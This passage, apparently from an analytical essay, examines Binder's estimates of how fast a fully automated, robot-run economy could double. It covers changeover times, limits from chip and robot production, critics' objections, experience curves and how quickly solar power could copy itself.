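| Twice the capital for mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Part of output goes to consumers | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

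Before consumption, the economy doubles in about 14 months at emergency utilisation and about 9 months if plant never stops.

The third row is probably too favourable. Binder doubles mining and fuel capital to cover both poorer ores and the switch to renewable power, but the resulting growth rate of 0.70 is well above the 0.45 to 0.50 that he calculates for solar power with batteries or for nuclear power at 2030 costs. If delays slow an electrified economy about as much as they slow the others, its growth rate would be 0.40 to 0.44, and it would double in 19 to 21 months. That is a better estimate than 14 months for an economy that avoids fossil fuels.

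Consumption slows growth further. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the flow of goods and services to people. This is twice the doubling time of about ten months at full reinvestment, so "half its output" must mean half of the surplus left after replacing worn-out capital.

For the last row of the table, he used a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later. The best growth rate in this model is

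g = (r − i) / θ

where r is the Von Neumann growth rate, i is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and θ measures how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer. A high θ favours consuming now, because future people will be rich anyway. Published estimates of θ mostly lie between 1 and 2. Binder's results correspond to a θ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, which is high by normal standards but could reflect the risk of a catastrophe. At emergency utilisation, the planner reinvests a little over half the surplus and the economy doubles in 2.2 years.

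No planner would make this choice. Binder expects competition between firms and countries to push saving higher, because those that reinvest less soon fall behind.

### Other industrial countries

Binder repeated the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to check whether American industry needs unusually little capital. He used coarser tables with 45 industries, treating labour as free. Germany has the lowest rate, 0.39 a year, a doubling in 1.8 years. France has 0.68, a doubling in one year. He excluded higher figures for Britain, because of a problem in the capital data, and for Ireland, where multinational companies book profits from production elsewhere. The average of the other 16 is 0.54, the same as the American rate in these tables.

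The American rate is 0.61 when computed with 398 industries, so coarser tables seem to give slightly low results. The comparison shows that the estimate does not depend on American data, although all the countries share similar technology and accounting methods. It omits China, the largest manufacturer, which is not in the OECD.

### A maximum that assumes full automation

Binder calls his result both a maximum growth rate and a conservative lower bound. It is a maximum for an economy that keeps its 2017 production methods. Because better methods could make growth faster, it is also a lower bound, but only if automation succeeds and people use it to expand industry.

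The calculation also relies on averages from existing plants. A new smelter may have a worse site, with a weaker power connection and less water. On the other hand, the 2017 methods include a good deal of spending that is needed only because the workers are human.

None of this gives a probability that full automation will happen. Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said "very little about its likelihood."

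Binder acknowledges that full automation is an assumption. He argues that economists who expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth are implicitly predicting that it will not happen. His numbers largely support this interpretation. If owners reinvested only a fifth of the surplus, the growth rate would fall from 0.59 to about 0.12, and the economy would still double every six years. Someone who accepts full automation but expects ordinary growth must therefore identify some other obstacle, such as strict regulation almost everywhere or an input that cannot expand with the rest.

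The assumption is also somewhat narrower than it sounds, because Binder's rates depend mainly on automating manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities. The economy could grow just as fast if people still did the teaching and nursing, but growth would be slower if robots could not maintain power stations.

### Whether chip production could keep up

Critics mention advanced chips more than any other input. A commenter on Binder's post suggested that doubling cutting-edge chip production every year could plausibly be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital with current technology. The chip industry is complex and has long lead times, so more spending might not be enough to expand it quickly. Chips might limit the fourth doubling even if they did not limit the first. The commenter still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely.

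*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* supports this concern with figures on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the finest patterns on chips. ASML produces about 65 of these machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months, and its specialised suppliers also have limits. The paper considers AI that does all the engineering, but it doesn't consider humanoid robots, so its argument applies only partly to Binder's economy. Chips are already scarce, however. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that in 2026 the head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC said cloud companies had told him that its chips, not electricity, were the bottleneck for new data centres.

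Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that his calculation concerns an economy that has already adapted its industries for growth, so the present shortage is a different problem. In such an economy, chips are a small part of physical capital even at pessimistic costs, and a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. At a growth rate of 0.79 a year, the economy more than triples in 18 months, so it would have to order lithography machines for that larger size. That would be a heavy burden if chips were a third of output, but all electronics together make up only 6.4 per cent.

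This is a good answer for steady growth, but it does not help at the start, when the first additional machines arrive only after the full lead time. Binder also acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail and that a larger industry might contain a hidden bottleneck.

Binder's data make this quite likely. The official capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, so each of the 398 detailed industries is assigned the capital-to-output ratio of its broad industry. Chip plants are therefore given the same ratio as the rest of the electronics industry, although they need far more equipment per dollar of sales than a company that assembles computers. He also treats the American economy as closed, while the most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan and the machines that print them from the Netherlands.

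Higher chip costs alone would probably not prevent fast growth, since the economy still doubles in 18 months at emergency utilisation when robots and computing cost ten times as much. Binder conceded that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth a lot, but he expected the effect to be temporary because the cost of running AI keeps falling. The tenfold test also assumes that chipmakers can always buy more equipment at some price. Testing whether ASML and its suppliers could double their output every year would require a separate model.

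## How long the changeover from today's economy would take

A fully automated economy could not grow at its maximum rate immediately, because today's economy produces mostly for consumers, and assets such as shopping centres do not help build steelworks. Machinery is only about 1 per cent of American output, far below its share in the mix of industries that would grow fastest. The economy would first have to use its few existing machine tools to expand the industries that produce machines, metals and factories.

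### Feeding a new sector from the old economy

Binder began with a simple model. Each year, investors put a share s of GDP into a new sector that robots run and that reinvests everything it produces. If the old economy's GDP stays at Y, the new sector's capital K grows by

dK/dt = gK + sY

where g is the maximum growth rate. Starting from nothing, the new sector has capital of (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1) after t years. Binder treats the economy as having doubled when this equals the old economy's capital, kY, where k is capital per unit of yearly output. That happens after

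T = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × k/s)

With g = 0.6 and k = 3, roughly the American ratio, the formula gives:

| Share of GDP invested in the new sector | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years |
| 5% | 6.0 years |
| 1% | 8.7 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years |

Binder's own estimates of the changeover time are about five years with 13 per cent invested and about twelve with 0.1 per cent. Investing a tenth as much adds less than four years, because the new sector soon grows mainly from its own output. The growth rate, g, matters more. With 13 per cent invested, halving g to 0.3 raises the time to 6.9 years. If g is 0.42, about what an electrified economy with construction delays might reach, the changeover takes 5.6 years.

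Most of the growth comes late, so the first year or two would look like an ordinary investment boom. If the new sector receives 13 per cent of GDP, its capital equals 6 per cent of the old economy's after one year, 17 per cent after two, 36 per cent after three and 72 per cent after four.

The United States invests about 18 per cent of its GDP, and physical capital, including housing, accounts for 13 percentage points of that. Binder considers 13 per cent of GDP a rough upper bound on investment in the new sector, but it is probably too high because most investment replaces worn-out buildings and equipment. If the full 13 per cent went to the new sector, the old economy would shrink instead of staying constant as the model assumes. If the new sector received 4 per cent of GDP, doubling would take 6.4 years.

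However, a k of 3 is too high for the new sector. To grow by 0.6 a year from its own net output, it can have only about 1.7 units of capital per unit of that output. Its output would therefore match the old economy's after 3.6 years, although its capital would take 4.5 years to catch up.

### Rebalancing 71 industries

The simple model assumes that all investment is interchangeable, but house builders cannot switch to making lathes. Binder therefore modelled the changeover with the 2017 American tables, simplified to 71 industries because the full set took too long to compute.

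In this model, a planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows. New investment must come from what remains after supplying other industries, replacing worn-out capital and keeping household consumption at its present level. Net exports also stay fixed.

Because of the turnpike theorem, the result hardly depends on what the planner ultimately wants. Whether the goal is shoes or tanks in 20 years, the planner should spend most of that time building machine works and power stations. The theorem applies only to distant goals, so a government that needs weapons in two years would do better to start making them immediately.

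Industries grow at very different speeds during the changeover. Output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, since it starts far below what fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities are slowest. Electricity is already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare investment to redirect towards it, and power stations need a great deal of capital. The next table follows the output of utilities, Binder's stand-in for the size of the whole economy:

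| Assumptions | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Doubling time at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current operations | 4.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| Central robot and computing costs, current operations | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| Central costs, emergency utilisation | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

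The second doubling takes about half as long as the first, and by the third the economy is close to its maximum growth rate.

These figures assume that new capital starts producing immediately. The next table, which assumes emergency utilisation, adds construction lags and caps the share of GDP that the planner can save. Each cell shows the years until energy output doubles, with the years until it quadruples in brackets.

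| Maximum savings rate | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 (3.8) | 4.1 (6.0) | 5.6 (7.8) |
| 50% | 2.6 (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| 30% | 3.8 (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (over 10) |

Binder thinks a robotic economy would have an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years and concludes that energy output would probably double in four to five years. Saving more than about 70 per cent of GDP does not help, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster.

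The range of four to five years also depends on existing plant running around the clock from the start. At current operating hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with no lag. If a half-year lag added as much time as it does at emergency utilisation, the total would be about six years. Six years seems a better estimate for a country that automates its industry without treating doing so as an emergency.

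Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most. The country has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but people need most of them for the goods and services they use now, and much of the rest is housing, which is no use for building factories.

### People as the first workforce

Robots would be scarce at first, so people would do much of the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar treat human labour directed by AI as the first stage of an industrial explosion. An AI system could plan the work, find faults and guide workers through unfamiliar jobs.

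Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers at this stage. Physical goods would cost more at first, idle factories would reopen, and factory employment might rise. Some of this work could speed up automation, since developers already train robots on recordings of people operating machines by remote control.

This stage could not last through many doublings. Suppose half of all workers have physical jobs, and AI takes over the work of the other half. If everyone displaced moves into physical work, the physical workforce doubles once and then stops growing. AI direction might also raise output per worker, but growth beyond that would require robots.

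### How quickly robot production could grow

Binder's model goes from almost no robots to more than 20 million after about four years, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year at emergency utilisation. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study from Epoch AI, estimated how much the actual supply chain could produce. Across the five types of robot they examined, production is doubling about every three years on average:

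| Type | Production in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The growth in humanoid robot production is the least reliable guide to the future. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers use the robots for research or marketing because humanoids cannot yet do much useful work.

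The tightest limit on humanoid production is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The design that Denain and Rivière used needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each type for about 500,000 humanoids if nothing else used them. That is still 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Hands as complex as those of Tesla's latest robot could triple the number of reducers each humanoid needs.

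Reducers should be much easier to make in larger numbers than advanced chips, because their tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres and their factories don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand suddenly rose.

Factories also take time to build. In China, a robot factory could open 6 to 9 months after construction starts, while most Western countries would need two years or more. Converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. These workforces are small enough that human labour should not hold back the first wave of robots.

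Wartime production shows how fast output can rise when governments and buyers badly want something. During the Second World War, American tank production increased about 4.5-fold a year at its fastest and fighter production 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber output grew about as fast as tank output, but building that industry from almost nothing took four years. Like solar panels, these were single products that could draw on a much larger economy.

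Denain and Rivière considered a scenario in which demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027. They think that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If production then kept doubling every year, the total stock at the end of 2031 would be at most about 4 to 9 million humanoids at the lower production rates and 14 to 29 million at the higher ones.

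Binder's starting figure of 20 million robots is optimistic but not absurd. It fits only the higher of Epoch AI's ranges, which cover the whole world, while Binder's robots would all be in the United States. But his robots need not be humanoids, and many jobs require only an arm on a wheeled base. Epoch AI's study also assumes that ordinary engineers manage the expansion and that robots do not help build more robots.

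### Tasks that resist automation

The most developed economic argument against very fast growth is that production depends on its slowest steps. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these steps weak links. In their model, abundant output from one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of GDP, output is multiplied by

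(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily tasks can substitute for one another. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.5, which makes the exponent 1. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so infinitely productive software development would raise GDP by only 2 per cent. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by 50 per cent.

They then simulated the future, based on American automation since 1950. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but output is only 4 per cent above its previous trend by 2040 and 19 per cent above it by 2060. Growth becomes explosive if machines eventually take over every task, but if people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, it finally slows to the rate at which people improve at them. The two cases look almost the same for the first 75 years.

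Binder argues that displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. This is a good answer to the 50 per cent figure, which assumes that nobody changes jobs. If the displaced cognitive workers took up the remaining human work and doubled the labour available for it, output would double under Jones and Tonetti's other assumptions.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a larger effect with the same σ. If people must still do a tenth of tasks, moving all workers into those tasks gives them ten times the labour. Abundant output from the automated tasks raises production another tenfold, for a total gain of 100-fold. This assumes practically unlimited AI labour, but they estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million human-equivalent workers. If a quarter of tasks remain unautomated and σ is one third, their formula gives only an eightfold gain, which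 they accept could prevent explosive growth.

The main disagreement is about how quickly automation will spread. Jones and Tonetti treat AI as the continuation of a long process in which the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. Binder's timeline starts once machines can do every task. Jones and Tonetti's simulations are therefore evidence that full automation may be far away, but they provide little evidence about growth afterwards. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over.

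The changeover also depends on which tasks are hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Keeping people in kindergartens and sport could hold back GDP without slowing steel production, but robots that could not do electrical work could not maintain a factory.

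In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy pointed out that automation has already transformed dock work, factories and calculation, while American growth stayed near 2 per cent a year. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", including scarce materials, missing training data, and crops and experiments that take a fixed time. Besiroglu answered that past inventions each automated a small part of production, whereas advanced AI could take over many tasks at once, and that researchers could run many experiments in parallel.

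Clancy thought each obstacle could be overcome but doubted that AI would overcome all of them quickly. Assuming the arrival of AI that can do most or all human tasks, he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that the economy would grow at least ten times as fast as in the past century for a decade or more, while Besiroglu gave 65 per cent. Clancy's argument applies more strongly to the last stages of automation than to growth after automation is complete, so it is mainly a reason to expect a slow start.

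### Diminishing returns and missing buyers

Samuel Hammond raised a different objection in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). In the AK model, output keeps growing only if doubling capital exactly doubles output. If returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually fades, and if they increase slightly, output becomes infinite in finite time. Hammond considers a model this sensitive useful for thought experiments but not for forecasts.

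Diminishing returns to capital matter more for the distant future than for the first few doublings. Suppose output grows in proportion to K^0.9 instead of K, where K is the amount of capital. After capital has increased tenfold, each unit of capital produces 79 per cent as much as at the start, and after a thousandfold increase, 50 per cent. By then growth has slowed considerably, but output has doubled about nine times.

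Hammond also argued that research cannot make up for diminishing returns indefinitely, because ideas are getting harder to find. According to a study he cites, American research productivity halves every 13 years. Erdil and Besiroglu had already allowed for this, and found that growth still accelerates if output rises at least in proportion to K^0.68, provided that the returns to research stay as they have been in the past. Hammond expects those returns to shrink towards zero. If he is right, growth may not accelerate, but Binder's estimate would not be affected, because it doesn't include research.

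Demand is a more immediate problem. Hammond argues that if owners spent their income only on building more capital, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the country would be left with unused industrial capacity, much like China's empty cities. Even rich people can consume only so much, because they have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they own.

Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That leaves room for more than three doublings. But workers who lost their wages would have little money to buy this output unless they owned shares or received government payments. Hammond's objection is therefore strongest against an expansion that depends on private profit. A government building up its industry for military reasons would not need consumers to buy the output.

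### Regulation

Governments could also slow or block the changeover. Clancy lists planning permission, environmental assessments, aviation rules and professional licences among the existing obstacles, and new laws on AI would add to them. Democracies usually take years to change such rules.

Binder argues that stopping the expansion everywhere would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and if only the United States held back, China would gain a much larger industrial base. Erdil and Besiroglu compare the problem to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons but not prevented it. They also cite Britain's bans on machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated these bans between the 1780s and the 1840s, and Britain eventually repealed them.

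The British case shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence on whether a government could restrict factories at home, where inspectors can easily find them. None of these replies rules out a delay of several years, which would be long compared with Binder's estimate for the whole changeover.

In Binder's own model, leaving a finished power station idle while it awaits inspection or a grid connection has the same effect as a longer construction lag. A one-year lag raises the first doubling time from 2.4 years to 5.6. He found that the time rises roughly linearly with the lag, so a two-year lag would mean about nine years. Waiting for a permit before construction starts does less harm, since it ties up no materials and firms can apply in advance.

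Binder considers a few years of slow adoption negligible compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is fair when estimating the decade in which the expansion will happen, but those years would matter a lot to a government deciding how to respond once AGI exists.

### What AI has added to growth so far

Some economists expect AI to have little effect on growth for years. As Jones and Tonetti report, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that it would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. The best argument for a low figure is that a technology raises output only when firms use it, and only on tasks where it saves them money.

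Binder objects that Acemoglu's estimate essentially assumes AI will stay as capable as it was in 2023. AI has improved greatly since then, so the estimate is a poor guide to the coming years. However, AI's measured effect remains small.

Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* to estimate how much building data centres has added to the American economy. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. Yet it has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, mainly because about three-quarters of the additional spending goes on imports. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total gain to about 0.6 per cent.

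These figures measure extra spending and exclude any productivity gains. Furman thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also found small effects in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), and concluded that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. Economists still put the underlying growth rate at around 2 per cent a year, according to the October news report *US growth boosted by AI, but no sign of a turning point* (2026).

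Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the opposing view that firms are starting to benefit from AI after years of learning to use it. If so, current statistics understate what AI will add. In any case, the small effects so far are weak evidence about a robotic economy, because today's AI does not run mines or build power stations.

Binder's model holds net exports fixed, so the United States has to build all its additional machinery itself. A country that could import machines, as American companies now import much of their computing equipment, might complete the changeover faster, at least while other countries were willing to sell.

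Binder also expects the economy to shift towards automation and capital goods before AGI arrives, which would shorten the changeover. So far, the shift has been narrow. According to Furman's figures, private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 per cent of GDP since 2023–24, and spending on factory construction fell by 22 per cent in the past year.

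## How short doubling times could become

The estimate of roughly one year assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017. Binder notes that American firms chose those methods for human workers at human wages. He also expects technology to change within a few doublings, once AI minds vastly outnumber human ones. Better methods and cheaper or smaller machines could all make growth faster, until construction delays or the energy supply limited it.

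### Making better use of known methods

Binder recalculated the maximum growth rate using only methods that firms use or have used. If plants run around the clock and builders match the fastest construction times on record, the 2017 methods give growth of 0.68 a year, a doubling in about 12 months. Removing everything that exists only because workers are human raises the rate to 0.88. For example, a mining company without staff needs no offices, canteen or payroll system, and its trucks need no cabs. Binder is most confident about this change, although he had to guess how much legal and management work an automated firm would still need.

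Forethought's guess that AI management would shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four looks much too high for existing plants. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder estimates that AI could close about a third of this gap, which would raise output by roughly 12 per cent. The rest of the gap reflects location, pricing and measurement errors.

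Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. If the economy doubles every year, it will be about a billion times larger by the time a 30-year machine wears out, so the machine's last decades hardly matter. Binder discussed this argument for disposable infrastructure in his July 2026 interview with Moorhouse. It is hard to say how much capital such equipment would save, because foundations would still have to support their loads and cables would still have to carry their current. Binder's upper estimates for each type of equipment came from the AI model Claude and were not based on measurements.

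Cheap labour would also change how firms produce things. Robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the present wage, so firms would use more labour and fewer labour-saving machines. In Binder's model, half of all industries cut the process equipment they need per unit of output by more than half. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, and this fall would be far larger.

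Older American production methods provide a partial check on how short doubling times could become. If labour were free, the US economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017. Companies replaced workers with machines over those decades, so a modern steel mill employs fewer people but needs more equipment per tonne of steel. An economy with robot workers may therefore do better with the older kind of mill.

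Binder used a model to select the best methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 products that have stayed similar enough to compare. Robots and computers always came from 2017. An aluminium smelter from 1972 also had to use the construction methods and even the law firms of 1972, so the model could not freely combine the best parts of each period.

| Production methods | Growth a year | Doubling time |
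|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without offices and other human needs | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| As above, with better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Older methods for the most comparable products, without human needs | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
| Older methods for all 97 products, with better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

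Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The lower half of this range has better support. The rate of 1.12 relies on comparisons in physical units, such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, while the highest rates also rely on inflation-adjusted sales figures and the guesses about equipment.

All these rates assume that the economy reinvests its whole surplus and keeps its present energy sources. In a later calculation without construction delays, Binder found that an economy with no human needs could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year on today's energy supply, but only 0.48 a year, a doubling in 17 months, on today's solar panels. To double in four to eight months without fossil fuels, an economy would need better solar power or another clean source.

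### Learning from production

The unit cost of a product usually falls as cumulative production rises, and an experience curve describes how much. If robots and the factories that make them cost half as much, the same output would build twice as many, and the growth rate would double.

Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. They range from 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware and from 2 to 10 for energy technologies, and the estimate for the economy as a whole is 3. Computer chips are an exception, at only 0.2. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates 1 for robots but does not provide the raw data. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every 1 to 5 doublings of the robot stock.

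Suppose that it takes three doublings, and that the first takes a year:

| Doublings | Size at the end | Time for each doubling | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 8 times | 1 year | 3 years |
| 4 to 6 | 64 times | 6 months | 4.5 years |
| 7 to 9 | 512 times | 3 months | 5.3 years |
| 10 to 12 | 4,096 times | 6.5 weeks | 5.6 years |
| 13 to 15 | 32,768 times | 3 weeks | 5.8 years |

Each group of three takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is

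3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) = 6 years

Some physical limit must stop the acceleration before the six years are up. That total would be 2 years if the growth rate doubled with every doubling of the economy, and 10 years if it doubled only after every five. If the rate rose smoothly instead of in steps, the six years would shrink to about 4.3.

Past experience curves may not hold at such speeds. Costs fell as production grew, but also as years passed and researchers kept working. If some of the improvement came from research that takes a fixed time, such as testing how a new alloy ages, that part would lag behind an economy that doubles every few months. The figure of three for the whole economy comes from a study of how much research effort it takes to raise productivity, so applying it to production assumes that research grows as fast as output.

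AI might also learn more than people do from each robot it builds. If it learned ten times as much, it would reach a given doubling time with a tenth as many robots, a little over three doublings earlier. An advantage that kept widening as production grew would matter far more. This could happen if human engineers ran out of improvements they could find while AI kept finding more. No data exist yet to distinguish these possibilities.

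Davidson and Hadshar calculated that doubling times could fall below a day before robots reached the number the Earth can support. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If each robot used 100 watts, as a human body does, 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run about 10^14 robots, a billion times as many as people have built. If every three doublings in the number of robots halved their cost, and the doubling time with it, that increase would cut a doubling time of one year to several hours.

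This counts the increase from too low a starting point. The doubling time of one year applies to a whole economy of mines, factories and power stations, which is already enormous. The same 5 per cent of sunlight is only about 500 times the energy people use now, so the whole economy could double about nine times before using that much. Nine doublings would shorten the doubling time eightfold, to six or seven weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge the problem in a caveat, noting that factories or infrastructure with a slower experience curve could hold back the robots.

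### Smaller machines

Small machines can work faster for their size. If every dimension of a lathe is reduced fivefold and its parts move at the same speed as before, each movement covers a fifth of the distance and takes a fifth of the time. The small lathe and the parts it makes have 1/125 of the original mass, but it makes five times as many parts in the same time, so it processes its own weight in metal five times as fast. If every machine in a factory behaved like this, the factory could copy itself in a fifth of the time.

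An engineer who commented on Binder's work used this argument to estimate a doubling time of about five weeks. He or she started with a human-staffed machine shop that could reproduce its own equipment in about a year. Running the shop day and night and using short-lived equipment shortened the time, but making everything five times smaller shortened it most. By the scaling rule, the full-sized version would take about 25 weeks, which is within Binder's range of four to eight months. Some equipment, including ovens and electric motors, does not speed up in this way.

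A tiny factory makes tiny products, which have few uses. But it could make copies of itself at that size for most of the available time and build full-sized machines near the end, much as in the turnpike theorems.

The estimate of five weeks is much less reliable than Binder's range. The estimate covers a machine shop that can buy metal, chips and electricity, whereas a robotic economy has to produce them. Parts a fifth of the size also need tolerances five times finer. Relative to their weight, the small machines process more metal and therefore use more power, so the power supply would have to multiply as fast as the machines do.

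Nanotechnology would take the same idea much further, using very small machines that could build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar treat it as the last stage of an industrial explosion. Small objects have more surface area relative to their volume, so they can absorb material faster. The first machines could be simple, as long as they could follow an AI's instructions to stop copying themselves and start building more complex machines. On this basis, Forethought suggests that such machines could eventually replicate in a few days or weeks.

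Nobody has built anything of this kind, and there is little basis for predicting when AI could. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but not about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop.

### Comparisons with living things

The estimate for nanotechnology relies partly on biology. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could go on to build complex machines, so they look at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and populations of rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a doubling time of days or weeks is a reasonable limit on how fast robots could reproduce.

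One reader objected that animals' doubling times are not a lower limit. Animals did not evolve to reproduce as fast as physics allows, just as cheetahs did not evolve to run as fast as a vehicle can go. If flies can double their numbers in days, then doubling in days is possible, and a good enough designer might do better.

The opposite view is that evolution has already come close to what physics permits. The forum question *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* quotes an argument that living cells are practically optimal nanomachines because they use almost as little energy as physics allows. The questioner doubted this because the limit used, Landauer's, applies to computation, and most cells are not computers. "Optimal" here means that cells could not improve in one respect without getting worse in another. Even if that were true, a different design might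 still reproduce faster by doing worse in some other respect.

Biologists have reason to think that even bacteria could divide faster. The time it takes to copy a genome and build ribosomes, the large structures that make proteins, limits how quickly a cell can divide. But Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* describes several ways around these limits, such as simplifying the genome and ribosomes or selecting for faster mutants.

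Animal growth rates therefore don't limit how fast industry could grow, but they don't prove that industry could match them either. A fruit fly grows on sugars and proteins that other organisms have made, so it has what the literature on self-reproducing systems calls low closure. A robotic economy has to start from rock, air and sunlight. Algae are the closest comparison because they live on sunlight and simple nutrients, and the fastest double every couple of hours in good conditions. But as Binder points out, algae cannot generate electricity, hold a large rigid structure or send energy over long distances.

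### How fast a power supply can copy itself

Of the industries Binder examined, energy production takes the longest to reproduce itself. A solar panel that takes 100 units of energy to make and delivers 10 a day has an energy payback time of ten days. If all energy comes from such panels and all of it goes into making more, the supply grows continuously at 10% a day and doubles in about seven days (0.693 × 10). An economy powered by these panels can't keep growing faster than that, even if its other industries could reproduce themselves more quickly.

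In an economy running on today's solar panels, the power industry would take 1.6 years to generate as much energy as it took to build, according to Binder's input-output tables. The steel industry would take less than three weeks to make the steel needed to replace itself. Faster growth on solar energy is physically possible, since duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles every few days on sunlight.

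Binder then designed a solar power system for rapid reproduction, with Claude's help. The panels last one year instead of 25, so they need much less protective material. Their light-absorbing layer is less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick and made of perovskite, which manufacturers do not yet produce at scale. With batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 km long, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

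Such a system could double in seven days if building factories took no energy and production were instantaneous. Including the energy needed to build the smelters, factories and vehicles raises the minimum to 13 days, because in a fast-growing economy those factories are young and have not yet produced much. Processing and construction times raise it to 16 days. Across Binder's four versions of the design, with and without batteries or long power lines, the minimum ranges from 9 to 23 days. Adding up to 12 days of transport and waiting at every step of the supply chain raises the minimum to about a month at most.

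More efficient chemistry would help somewhat. Extracting a metal from its ore takes a minimum amount of energy, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. If every material were produced with the minimum energy, the same system would generate as much energy as was used to build it in about three days instead of ten.

These limits apply only to energy production. When Binder made energy free in his model of existing methods, the maximum growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because steel and machine tools then limited growth. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with the new power system, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains. A doubling time of a few weeks would therefore require new production methods for nearly everything, and Binder has worked them out only for energy.

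### Construction delays

The effect of construction delays at higher growth rates follows from a simple equation. Suppose capital K can produce new capital at a rate of aK a year, but each new machine or building takes a time L to become useful. The capital that starts work today is then what the economy produced L years ago:

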